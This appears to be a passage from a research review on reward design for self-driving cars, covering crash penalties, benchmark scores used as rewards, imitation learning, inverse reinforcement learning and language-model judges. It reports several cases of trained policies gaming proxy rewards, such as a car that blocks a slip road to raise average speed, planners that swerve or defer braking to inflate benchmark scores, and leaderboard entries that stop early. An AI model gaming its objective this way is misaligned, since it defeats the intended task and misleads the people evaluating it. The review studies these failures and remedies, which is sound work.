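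Knox and colleagues reply that training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or that the designer can phase the penalty in. With a penalty of 20, the same clumsy policy has an expected return of 4 and keeps driving. As its driving improves, the designer raises the penalty step by step to its true value. The low early penalty is a temporary form of shaping, so it does not change which policy is best in the end. Phasing does not solve the statistical problem of large penalties, which returns once the penalty reaches its true value.

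Experiments confirm that cars can learn to stay put, though not always because of a heavy penalty. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that policies barely moved when trained on a reward that had penalties but no term for progress. A different reward, with large safety penalties, produced comfortable but often overly cautious driving.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) deals with the problem by keeping the collision penalty small, so that early in training a car that starts to drive does not score worse than one that stays parked. Its reward gives 100 points for completing a route, reduces them for lesser faults such as speeding, and ends the drive at a collision with a deduction of one point. By the test that Knox and colleagues used, a car that crashes halfway earns 49 points and a parked car earns none. A car that finishes without a fault still earns the most, so the reward describes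 the ideal drive correctly, but it gives an imperfect policy the wrong incentives about which risks to take.

Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would give the penalty a basis outside the training process. The U.S. Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, but a reward based on that figure would not necessarily be strict. If a mile of travel were worth a total of one dollar to everyone concerned and deaths were the only harm, driving would be worthwhile up to a rate of one death every 11.6 million miles, nearly eight times the American death rate in 2025. A reward strict enough to require Mobileye's target would have to value a life far more highly than the government does, or value travel at far less than one dollar a mile.

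### Rewards since the survey

Later work has corrected some of these faults, but others persist. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sorted the terms of published rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Most of the papers they reviewed added the terms up, which gives safety no priority when it conflicts with progress. Many gave the same penalty for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed, and nine left out comfort. None adjusted the reward to the driving context, such as the weather or the type of road. Apart from the manual checks by Knox and colleagues, they found no general method for validating a reward.

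The same group then designed its own reward in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025). It gives higher weights to more important goals, which is less rigid than a strict priority order. It also adds a risk penalty that rises as the car gets too close to another vehicle or an obstacle. For cars travelling in the same direction, the safe distance comes from RSS and assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can. At four metres per second, with the paper's settings, this distance is about 4.7 metres.

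They trained policies at seven intersections without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator and tested them at three others. Adding the risk penalty cut collisions from 35.5 to 19.6 percent of drives in moderate traffic and from 62.7 to 38.8 percent in the densest traffic. But the share of drives in which the car left the road rose from 0.2 to 7.3 percent in moderate traffic and from zero to 12.8 percent in the densest. The share of successful drives still rose in both conditions. The experiment compared the full reward only with reduced versions of itself, so it supports the risk penalty but does not show that the reward is better than those of other researchers.

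Under this reward, a car can also crash often and still score better than one that stays parked. Arrival earns up to 50 points, and a collision loses between 25 and 50, depending on speed. Counting only these final rewards, driving scores higher than parking whenever the car arrives in more than half of its attempts. The design was partly a response to a fault that Knox and colleagues had pointed out, in which a car blocked by an obstacle loses so many points by waiting that it scores better by hitting the obstacle. The new reward has no penalty for running out of time, but it penalizes departures from the desired speed, and a stationary car loses 0.125 points per step. Without discounting, waiting for 200 steps loses as many points as a slow collision.

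Shaping is also still in use. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards speed and penalises distance from the lane centre. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained one policy on a simple reward for reaching goals without colliding or leaving the road, and another on a reward that added terms for lane position, speed and comfort. These two examples do not establish whether shaping is as common as it was in the 19 papers.

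### Benchmark scores as rewards

Many designers now take their reward from a benchmark, a standard test that researchers use to compare driving systems. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes rewards built from such metrics, and others that a network learns, in one case from a benchmark's scores. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, audited what happens when training maximises a score of this kind. The score they examined most closely rates a four-second plan:

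$$\text{score} = (\text{no collision} \times \text{on the road}) \times \frac{5\,\text{progress} + 5\,\text{time to collision} + 2\,\text{comfort}}{12}$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1. A plan that causes a collision with another vehicle scores 0. A car that safely stays put when it could have moved gets 0 for progress but full marks on the other terms, so it scores 7/12. This score therefore passes the check that seven of the nine older rewards failed. Its indifference point is still very low, because driving scores higher on average than staying put as long as fewer than five plans in twelve end in a collision.

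The formula also has no term for driving in the right direction. Zhu and colleagues constructed 42 pairs of plans that were nearly identical in every scored respect, but one plan in each pair went against the direction of its lane, for an average of 8.8 metres. The average difference in score was 0.00002. When reinforcement learning raised the score of one planner, ReCogDrive-2B, from 0.863 to 0.905, the planner's compliance with lane direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967.

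The formula included comfort, but this made little difference because only 0.14 percent of the plans failed to meet the comfort thresholds. A policy could therefore drive much more roughly without losing points.

Some of the gains also depended on how the simulator carried out the plans. In one test, the car replanned every half second. When a simulated controller followed the plans, as in a real car, reinforcement learning raised the score of a planner called Qwen-Drive from 0.697 to 0.834. When the simulator instead moved the car exactly as planned, the same training lowered the score from 0.787 to 0.398, and the car left the road in 111 of 288 scenes, up from 26. The controller may have smoothed out erratic plans that the reward did not penalise, but Zhu and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

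Training on the score did not always have these effects. Another planner, NoRD, improved with both ways of carrying out the plans, kept to the lane direction more reliably, and planned smoother paths. It chose its plans from a fixed set derived from human driving, and it had more room to improve because it started from a much lower score.

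## Cases where a driving objective produced unintended behaviour

When a trained car misbehaves, the cause may be the reward, a rule that an engineer wrote by hand, or a learning algorithm that failed to find the behaviour the reward favoured. Knox and colleagues suggest checking the reward by taking a drive that contains the bad behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculating the return of both versions. If the original drive scores higher, the reward probably encourages the bad behaviour, whereas a lower score makes poor learning the likelier explanation.

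### Driving in circles and keeping to the centre

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes the best-known example of an agent that learned the wrong behaviour in a racing game. The designers wanted the agent to finish a boat race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the agent learned to circle through a few targets that kept reappearing.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the same fault with a hypothetical car that drives in circles to collect reward for progress and never reaches its destination. They found no loophole this blatant in the published work on driving, perhaps because designers who adjust their rewards by trial and error would notice and remove it.

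A reward for distance driven can favour driving in circles over reaching the destination. Suppose a car earns one point per metre and its destination is a kilometre away. Driving there earns 1,000 points and ends the drive, while circling a roundabout at five metres per second earns 3,000 points in ten minutes. Rewarding the net reduction in remaining distance removes this incentive because a full circle then earns nothing, as with potential-based shaping.

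A milder loophole occurred in a racing video game. Jaritz and colleagues wanted a car that drove the track as well as possible, but their reward, one of the nine that Knox and colleagues tested, also encouraged it to stay near the centre. Jaritz's team reported that the car always tried to stay there and that this was one reason it did not find the best racing line.

A racing car that stays in the centre of the road has to corner much more slowly than one that uses the full width. On a right-angled bend ten metres wide, with a radius of 50 metres along the centre line, a car that starts at the outer edge, touches the inner edge halfway round and drifts out again can follow a curve with a radius of about 79 metres. The highest speed at which tyres can hold a curve rises with the square root of its radius, so this car can corner about a quarter faster. The shaping term in the reward discouraged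 that line. The policy did what the reward specified, and the only harm was a slower lap.

### The car that never merges

The most informative experiment, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), simulated cars joining a motorway from a slip road. Most of the cars followed a standard model of human driving, in which a car goes as fast as it can and slows down when it gets too close to the one in front. A learned policy controlled the acceleration of the automated cars, using each car's position and speed and those of the cars directly ahead and behind.

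Pan and colleagues trained a policy to control automated cars merging onto a motorway. The true objective was short commutes with little acceleration, but the proxy used in training replaced commute time with the cars' average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the automated cars on the slip road so they never merged.

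A hypothetical example shows why a car can score well by not merging. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 23 metres per second. If it stays put, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second, and the average over all 21 is 23.8. The proxy reward, average speed, is therefore higher when the car doesn't merge, even though that car never reaches its destination.

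The reward clearly caused the misbehaviour here, because the policy that misbehaved scored higher on it than the policy that merged. But Pan and colleagues chose a faulty proxy on purpose, so their experiment shows what such a mistake can lead to, not how often designers make it.

Pan and colleagues tested four faulty proxy rewards in simulated traffic. Giving too little weight to acceleration did no harm. Giving too little weight to lane changes, replacing commute time with speed, and measuring speed only near the merge each caused the true reward to fall suddenly once the neural network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions. A designer who tested only smaller networks would have had little warning of them.

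Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a small policy that people had checked. For the speed proxy, 7 of the 23 policies were problematic. They report how often each of three detectors gave a problematic policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one. The rates were 53, 55 and 71 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

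Average speed is a less careless proxy than it may look, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes as long as cars behave roughly as people drive them. The connection breaks when a car parks on the slip road, which human drivers hardly ever do. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compared average speed with the true reward moment by moment in ordinary driving and found a positive correlation. Pan and colleagues compared the two across whole simulated runs and found a negative correlation in the merge task, but in none of their other environments.

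### Keeping a policy close to ordinary driving

Laidlaw and colleagues used this observation to prevent the failure. They started from a base policy that drives much as people do, and penalised the learned policy for getting into situations, or taking actions, that are rare under the base policy:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1\right]$$

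Here *J* is the average proxy reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and μ(*s*, *a*) is how often a policy is in situation *s* and takes action *a*. Suppose the base policy spends 0.1 percent of its time stationary on the slip road and the learned policy spends half its time there. The ratio of the learned policy's frequency to the base policy's is then 500, and χ² is about 249. A policy that drove exactly like the base policy would have a χ² of zero.

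The table gives the true reward in the merge task, in thousands, as the median of five training runs. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual actions | −1.29 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Training on the proxy alone made the result 25 times worse than the base policy's. With the full penalty, it achieved about five sixths of the improvement from training on the true reward. A flawed reward can therefore still be useful if the policy cannot fully exploit it.

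These results probably overstate how well the method works. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several values of λ and reported the one with the highest true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a designer who doesn't know the true reward cannot choose λ this way. They also found that policies trained with the original method still entered situations that the base policy never visited. The method uses a second network to estimate how unusual a situation is, and that network had not been trained enough. Training it more reduced the problem.

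One proposed method considers all reward functions that have a given correlation with the proxy reward in ordinary driving, and trains the policy on the one that gives it the lowest reward. In the traffic task, it achieved a higher average reward than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, with less variation, across a wide range of possible true rewards. The designer still has to guess the correlation, and both methods need a base policy that already drives acceptably.

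### Parking to protect a score

People can exploit a faulty objective too. The CARLA simulator project runs a public leaderboard where researchers compare driving software. It is meant to measure how well a car completes long routes full of hazards. Until 2025, the score for a route was the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty factor that started at 1 and shrank with every infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplied the factor by 0.5, and hitting a vehicle multiplied it by 0.6.

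Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out the best place to stop. Suppose infractions multiply the factor by *I* per kilometre on average, the route is *L* kilometres long, and the car stops after completing a fraction *x* of it. Then

$$\text{score}(x)\approx 100\,x\,I^{xL},\qquad x_{\text{best}}=-\frac{1}{L\ln I}$$

Each further kilometre adds to the distance but multiplies the whole score by *I*. With *I* estimated at 0.43 and the route length *L* at 10.3 kilometres, a car would score highest by stopping after 11.5 percent of the route, or about 1.2 kilometres. On routes of this length, any car with *I* below 0.907 would score higher by stopping early.

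They then added a rule that set the target speed to zero after 1.5 kilometres. For the version of their software trained on all the simulator's towns, the results were:

| | Route completed | Penalty factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| With the rule | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |

The score rose fivefold although the car drove no better. Zimmerlin and colleagues wrote the stopping rule themselves after analysing the formula. The policy, which they had trained to imitate another driving program, had not learned the rule.

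None of the good entries on the official test completed more than 18.1 percent of the route on average, and Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that all of them stopped early in some way. Weak driving could explain part of the low completion, but the CARLA team confirms that participants had discovered the strategy of stopping early. The team objected that participants were now trying to find the best moment to stop, and it changed the scoring formula in March 2025.

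Stopping was still a sensible choice for these cars. A value of 0.43 for *I* means hitting one or two vehicles per kilometre, and a car that drives so badly on a real road ought to stop. The rewards in the previous section had the opposite fault, since most of them gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway through its trip than to one that stayed parked. The old CARLA score failed because its organisers wanted to learn how well the cars drove, which they couldn't learn from a parked car.

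CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new penalty factor as 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is a weighted count of infractions. If infractions occur at a steady rate and their weights total *k* over the full route, the score after a fraction *x* of the route is 100*x*/(1 + *kx*). This always rises with *x*, so stopping early no longer raises the expected score.

The incentive to stop early can return when hazards are spread unevenly along a route. A car that has completed half a route without a fault has 50 points. If the second half would bring infractions with a total weight of 1.5, finishing the route would lower its score to 40. Collisions still carry the largest penalties, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), so a program that could predict a difficult stretch might still score higher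 by parking before it.

### Plans that brake later

Learned planners have also gained points on benchmarks without driving better. In one scene from the audit by Zhu and colleagues, a plan that swerved from side to side scored 0.979, while the human driver's path scored 0.878. The plan came from DiffusionDrive v2, whose benchmark score had improved through reinforcement learning. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed this planner's paths, the variation in heading fell by more than 70 percent, but the average score changed by less than 0.01.

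The effect of reinforcement learning on the planner Qwen-Drive depended on how the simulator carried out its plans. Training reduced the number of scenes in which the car left the road from 66 to 27 when a simulated controller followed the plans, but increased it when the car moved exactly as planned.

In an earlier set of tests with exact execution, Qwen-Drive planned four seconds ahead but made a new plan every half second, so the car carried out only the first half second of each. In 82.6 percent of plans, the car was due to slow down between half a second and one second ahead, but the next plan usually replaced this with a higher speed. In 196 of 287 scenes, each of the seven new plans set a higher speed than the plan before it had set for the same moment, by 2.2 metres per second on average. Before reinforcement learning, this happened in only one scene.

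For example, a plan might set the car's speed at 10 m/s after half a second and 9 m/s after one second. By the time the car reaches 10 m/s, a new plan has changed the next speed from 9 m/s to 11 m/s. The car keeps accelerating even though each plan includes braking. Zhu and colleagues show one scene in which this carried the car off the road at a junction.

The benchmark may encourage this by scoring each plan separately. A plan that moves fast now and brakes later can earn points for both progress and safety, even though the car never carries out the braking. This explanation fits the records, but Zhu and colleagues did not establish the cause. They did find that repeated planning mattered, since the way of carrying out the plan changed the score by only 0.005 when they kept the first plan fixed for all four seconds.

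Some of these problems show up in the second version of the benchmark, which also scores driving direction, lane keeping and comfort between successive plans. In its full test, reinforcement learning no longer improved ReCogDrive-2B's overall score, which was 0.278 before the training and 0.270 after it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In the original scenes, the model's score for comfort between successive plans fell from 0.764 to 0.329.

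### Whether more capable policies exploit rewards more

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect reward hacking to increase as agents become more capable. The merge experiment supports this, since only the larger networks learned to block the slip road. Pan and colleagues also let a policy of fixed size control acceleration in finer steps, and the true reward fell while the proxy stayed about the same. They tested longer training and better observations too, but only in a video game and a simulated epidemic.

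The networks in the merge experiment were very small by current standards. For the speed proxy, Pan and colleagues used a trusted reference policy with a single hidden layer of four units. Their results cover a stage at which a network first becomes able to find the loophole. Pan and colleagues also note that larger networks are not always more capable.

Among modern planners, the effect of size is mixed. Zhu and colleagues compared two versions of ReCogDrive, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. These are the changes in their scores:

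| Measure | 2 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | +0.042 | +0.035 |
| Driving in the right direction | −0.013 | −0.006 |
| Lane keeping | −0.058 | −0.025 |
| Comfort between successive plans | −0.436 | −0.564 |

The larger planner lost less on direction and lane keeping but more on comfort. Two sizes of one planner are too few to establish a trend with size.

There is better evidence that searching harder for a high score does damage. A method called TOAD leaves the network unchanged and searches for plans with a higher predicted score. As the search continued, the official score of the plan with the highest predicted score rose, but its compliance with lane direction fell. Compliance stayed higher when the choice of plan also penalised discomfort and straying far from the starting plan. These penalties work much like the one Laidlaw and colleagues used.

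### Failures on public roads

Accidents on real roads are harder to trace to an objective. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which made her path hard to predict. The software also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

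Uber's self-driving car recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian. Uber's engineers had programmed the car to hold back braking for one second while it checked the hazard, because false alarms could make it brake violently for no reason. They relied on the safety driver to step in. The car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Braking immediately would probably not have prevented the collision, but it would have reduced the speed of the impact.

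The engineers wrote the rule to prevent needless emergency stops, but it also delayed a necessary one. The investigators named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as one of the contributing factors. They described poor perception and a hand-written delay, but no learned reward.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and then stopped. According to the recall report that Cruise filed the following month, the software misidentified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor collision because it clears the road, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise attributed the error to the subsystem that detects collisions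 and chooses the response, and its report gives no evidence that a reward taught the car to pull over.

In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars over a feature that worked as designed. Its engineers had written a rule that conflicted with the law, which requires a full stop at stop signs. According to the recall report, the feature let cars roll through junctions with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 miles per hour, but only if the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and all the roads at the junction had speed limits of 30 miles per hour or less. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature and removed it with a software update.

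### What caused each failure

| Case | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Boat that circles for targets | Reward: points for targets instead of finishing |
| Racing car that keeps to the centre | Reward: a shaping term, at least in part |
| Car that never merges | Reward: average speed instead of commute time |
| CARLA entries that park early | Score formula, exploited with a hand-written rule in the best-documented entry |
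| Qwen-Drive leaving the road | Reinforcement learning combined with a change in how the simulator carried out plans; the role of the reward is unproven |
| Uber's delayed braking | Hand-written delay and poor perception |
| Cruise's pull-over | Wrong response after the software misjudged the collision |
| Tesla's rolling stops | Hand-written rule that worked as designed |

All the cases where a learned reward was clearly at fault come from games or simulations. According to the official accounts, the road cases were caused by engineers' rules and errors in perception. The road cases are therefore not direct evidence that rewards are more dangerous than rules. The Uber and Tesla cases show that a hand-written rule can also fail to express what people want from a car.

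## Why copying human drivers does not settle the objective

Engineers who distrust both hand-written rewards and hand-written rules can try to have a network learn what good driving is from recordings of human drivers. Tesla took this approach with version 12 of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software. According to InsideEVs, chief executive Elon Musk said that the system had no line of code for stopping at stop signs or leaving room for cyclists, and that it learned from videos of people driving Teslas. Teslarati reports that the network needed more than a million clips before it performed well.

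Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, compared this plan with the training of chatbots. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank the model's answers and further training makes the better ones more likely. Copying recorded drives corresponds to the text-prediction stage. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua doubted that one large network could become reliable enough, and objected that regulators could not dictate how it trades safety against usefulness, for instance in how fast it passes parked cars.

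### Common and incorrect, rare and correct

Imitation learning commonly maximises the likelihood of what human drivers did:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

Here *x* is the video up to now and *y* is the trajectory the human then drove. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a set of company slides, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz use the term "AV alignment problem" (AV stands for autonomous vehicle) for the fact that likelihood favours common, incorrect behaviour over rare, correct behaviour. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without coming to a full stop, so a network that copies them will do the same. The slides also mention reckless drivers and drivers who cut in line.

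Suppose three out of four drivers roll through a stop sign. The best possible prediction then gives rolling a probability of 75 percent, and its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the driver did) is 0.56. A model that gives a full stop a probability of 99 percent has an average loss of 3.46, about six times as high, even though the law requires a full stop. A car that picks its trajectory at random according to the first model's probabilities rolls through three signs in four, and a car that always takes the most probable trajectory rolls through all of them. Collecting more recordings doesn't help, because they contain the same habit.

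Engineers programmed the rolling stop into the Teslas recalled in 2022, but a network trained to imitate human drivers learns it without anyone deciding that it should.

### Two models with different faults

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a second objection in their October 2026 paper, using two hypothetical models. On a wide road, it hardly matters whether a car keeps slightly left or slightly right, and human drivers do both. A model has to spread its probability over these paths, and its loss rises a little whenever the spread is slightly wrong. Hazards are so rare that they barely affect the average loss, even if the model handles them terribly. Model A predicts human driving on wide roads better than model B but is worse in hazards. The 50 percent probability of hitting the hazard comes from the paper, and the other figures below are illustrative. They assume that human drivers keep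 left, centre and right in 25, 50 and 25 percent of cases, always steer around the hazard, and meet a hazard in one situation out of 100,000.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted left, centre, right on a wide road | 25%, 50%, 25% | 30%, 40%, 30% |
| Loss on wide roads | 1.040 | 1.060 |
| Predicted probability of hitting the hazard | 50% | 0.1% |
| Loss in hazards | 0.693 | 0.001 |
| **Average loss** | **1.040** | **1.060** |

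Model A has a lower average loss than model B, but a car that samples its path from A hits the hazard 500 times as often as one that samples from B. A's loss is 0.02 lower in almost every situation, and its failure in hazards adds only 0.000007 to its average loss. B would have the lower average loss only if hazards made up more than about 3 percent of situations. Even giving the human manoeuvre in hazards a probability of one in a million would add only 0.00014 to a model's average loss.

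The arithmetic is the same as in the overtaking example. The failure here comes from models having to be imperfect somewhere, since a perfect copy of the human drivers in this example would avoid the hazard every time. The other objection to imitation applies even to a perfect copy, which would still roll through stop signs.

### Why rare inputs take so long to learn

More data should help with hazards, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that the amount needed grows much faster than rarity alone would suggest. They analyse an artificial classification task in which nine out of ten inputs are noisy copies of one common input, each labelled by a coin flip. These inputs represent ordinary driving, where several actions are acceptable but the recording shows only one. The remaining tenth consists of many rare inputs, each with one fixed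 label. Their frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, in which the *r*-th most frequent input has a probability proportional to *r*^(−β), so a smaller β means a heavier tail.

A network with one hidden layer learns the task by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example. To learn the label of a rare input, the network has to move one component of its weights in a particular direction. The argument then compares two effects on that component after *T* examples:

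1. The rare input, with probability *p*, has appeared about *pT* times. Each appearance moved the component the same way, so the signal is proportional to *pT*.
2. The common input has appeared about 0.9*T* times. Even if the network already gives both labels a probability of one half, each observed label pulls the weights towards itself. These pulls average out to zero, but their sum wanders like a random walk and reaches a size of about √*T*. Inputs have *d* dimensions, and only about 1/√*d* of each pull falls along the component in question, which leaves noise of about √(*T*/*d*).

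The ratio of signal to noise has to be at least about 1 for the network to learn the label reliably:

$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td} \;\gtrsim\; 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T \;\gtrsim\; \frac{1}{d\,p^2}$$

With *d* = 1,000, an input that appears once in a million examples needs about a billion examples, in which it appears a thousand times. An input ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many.

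The last step turns this into a statement about overall error. If the network has learned the more frequent inputs and not the rest, its error ε is the total probability of the rest. For a Zipf distribution with β > 1, the probability of the rarest input it has to learn is then proportional to ε^(β/(β−1)), so

$$T \;\gtrsim\; \frac{1}{d\,\varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta-1)}}$$

For β = 2, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. For β = 1.25, it takes 1,024 times as much, and a hundredfold reduction takes 10²⁰ times as much. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare the second case with language models, for which they cite an error that falls more slowly than *T*^(−0.1). The match depends on β = 1.25, which they chose and did not measure in driving data.

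The article supports its argument with a calculation, not an experiment, and its noise estimate is incomplete. In the article's ideal network for the task, the hidden units that recognise rare inputs are switched off when the common input appears. A switched-off unit of this type receives no update, so common inputs would add no noise to it. The random walk therefore happens only while these units still respond to the common input, and the article doesn't show how long that lasts during training. Its claim that deeper networks would probably do even worse is a conjecture. As in Liu and Feng's theorem, the noise comes from ordinary driving, which suggests that choosing the training data carefully would help more than collecting more data of every kind.

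### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Another approach uses human driving to find a reward instead of copying the actions. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the recorded behaviour would be a good choice. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formulated the problem in 2000, pointed out that it has too many solutions. A reward of zero everywhere makes every way of driving optimal, including the recorded one. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a later version, narrows the choice by assuming that people mostly choose well but sometimes don't:

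$$P(\tau) \;\propto\; \exp\bigl(w\cdot\varphi(\tau)\bigr)$$

Here φ(τ) lists measurable features of a trajectory τ, such as its speed and the gaps it leaves, and *w* gives their weights. An inferred reward can apply in places where nobody recorded a drive. But if three in four drivers roll through the stop sign, the fitted reward for rolling exceeds the reward for stopping by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A policy trained to maximise that reward would roll every time, which is worse than the drivers it learned from. Designers don't have to set the weights with this method, but they still have to choose the features and decide which human habits count as mistakes.

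Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed starting from the designer's own reward in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They treated it as evidence about what the designer wanted, not as the objective itself:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\,P(w^*)$$

The designer wrote the weights *w̃* for a training environment *M̃*, and *w*\* are the weights the designer really wanted. A designer is more likely to write a reward that produces good behaviour in that environment, so any true reward consistent with that behaviour remains plausible. In one example, a robot meets lava, which was absent from the training environment. The written reward provides no evidence about lava, so a robot that plans cautiously goes around it. A car could avoid a flooded road in the same way, but it might also refuse to cross a harmless patch of fresh tarmac. Designers no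 longer have to foresee every situation in the reward they write, but they still have to supply a list of features that can represent the new danger and a prior belief about which rewards are plausible.

### Asking people to compare drives

Comparisons can separate what is correct from what is common. In the usual model, the probability that a person prefers drive *A* to drive *B* depends on the difference in their rewards:

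$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{R(B)-R(A)}}$$

If 95 percent of judges prefer the full stop, the fitted reward for stopping is about 2.9 higher, no matter how few drivers actually stop. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz say chatbots need RLHF because it distinguishes correct from incorrect in this way. *SafeAlign-VLA* (Tian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method of this kind for driving, DriveDPO, which trains on pairs of trajectories, one safe and one unsafe.

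The definition of good driving then depends on who judges and which pairs they see. Comparing single drives also does not determine the size of the crash penalty. If every judge prefers a parked car to a crash, a difference of 20 points fits their answers practically as well as a difference of 10 million. Yet that size determines how many crashes are acceptable under the reward, as Knox and colleagues showed with their indifference points. Judges would have to compare risks to determine it, such as a shorter trip with a one-in-a-million chance of a crash against a longer trip without that chance.

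### Letting a vision-language model judge the scene

Human judges cannot score millions of simulated moments, but a vision-language model, trained on images and text together, can score many of them. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses two such models to produce a reward. One of them, CLIP, measures how well an image matches a sentence. The reward rises the better an overhead view of the scene matches "The road is clear with no car accidents" and falls the better it matches "Two cars have collided with each other on the road".

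When an object detector finds a person, bicycle, motorcycle or animal in the camera image, a larger model, Qwen3-VL, uses several recent frames to describe the danger, such as a cyclist crossing ahead. CLIP then compares the camera image with that description. The combined score sets a desired speed, from zero in the most dangerous scenes to the maximum in the safest. The reward multiplies terms for matching this speed, keeping to the lane centre, pointing the right way and driving steadily. A collision adds a separate penalty. After training, the car drives without the vision-language models.

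Huang and colleagues trained the policy in one town of the CARLA simulator, among cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles, and compared it with 11 other reward designs. The table gives results for some of these designs on ten test routes in the same town, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | Routes completed | Collisions per episode | Speed at collision (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 0.20 | 1.75 |
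| VLM-RL (CLIP with fixed sentences) | 40% | 0.10 | 10.09 |
| Chen-SAC (hand-written sum) | 50% | 0.50 | 16.04 |
| ChatScene-PPO (hand-written, for smoothness) | 40% | 0.60 | 6.05 |
| Revolve (code written by a language model) | 40% | 0.60 | 10.33 |
| VLM-RM (CLIP, designed for robots) | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

DriveVLM-RL completed the most routes and collided at low speed, but it collided twice as often as VLM-RL, the group's earlier method. Neither difference is reliable with only three runs and ten routes, and the standard deviation of DriveVLM-RL's collision figure was 0.26, larger than the figure itself. VLM-RM avoided collisions by hardly moving. In four unfamiliar towns, DriveVLM-RL completed only 5.8 percent of routes on average, compared with 14.3 percent for ChatScene-PPO, though its collisions were still slower, at 4.9 km/h compared with 10.8 km/h.

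Huang and colleagues also removed the penalty for hitting pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Without it, DriveVLM-RL averaged 476 such collisions during training, compared with 608 for VLM-RL and 556 for ChatScene-PPO. The language-based reward may have reduced these collisions, but it was far from preventing them.

In another test, a policy trained on the language-based score alone, without the terms for speed, lane and heading, had few collisions (0.10 per episode) but completed only 40 percent of routes. The paper attributes this to "defensive stagnation", in which a car keeps the road clear by staying almost still. But the policy's average speed was 14.0 km/h, close to the full version's 14.5, so this explanation doesn't fit well.

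The system describes danger in sentences instead of a formula, but people still wrote those sentences. They also supplied ten reference descriptions of road scenes and the list of objects that trigger the larger model. That list includes zebras and giraffes but not a mattress on the road. The lane-centre term is ordinary reward shaping of the kind Knox and colleagues criticised.

### Correcting imitation with selected data and a reward

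Supporters of imitation can reply that engineers can adjust how often each situation appears in the training data. In the two-model example, showing hazards 3,000 times more often would raise them to 3 percent of the data, which would give model B the lower average loss. This changes how much each situation counts without changing what drivers did in it, as long as engineers select scenes by what the car's sensors could detect at the time.

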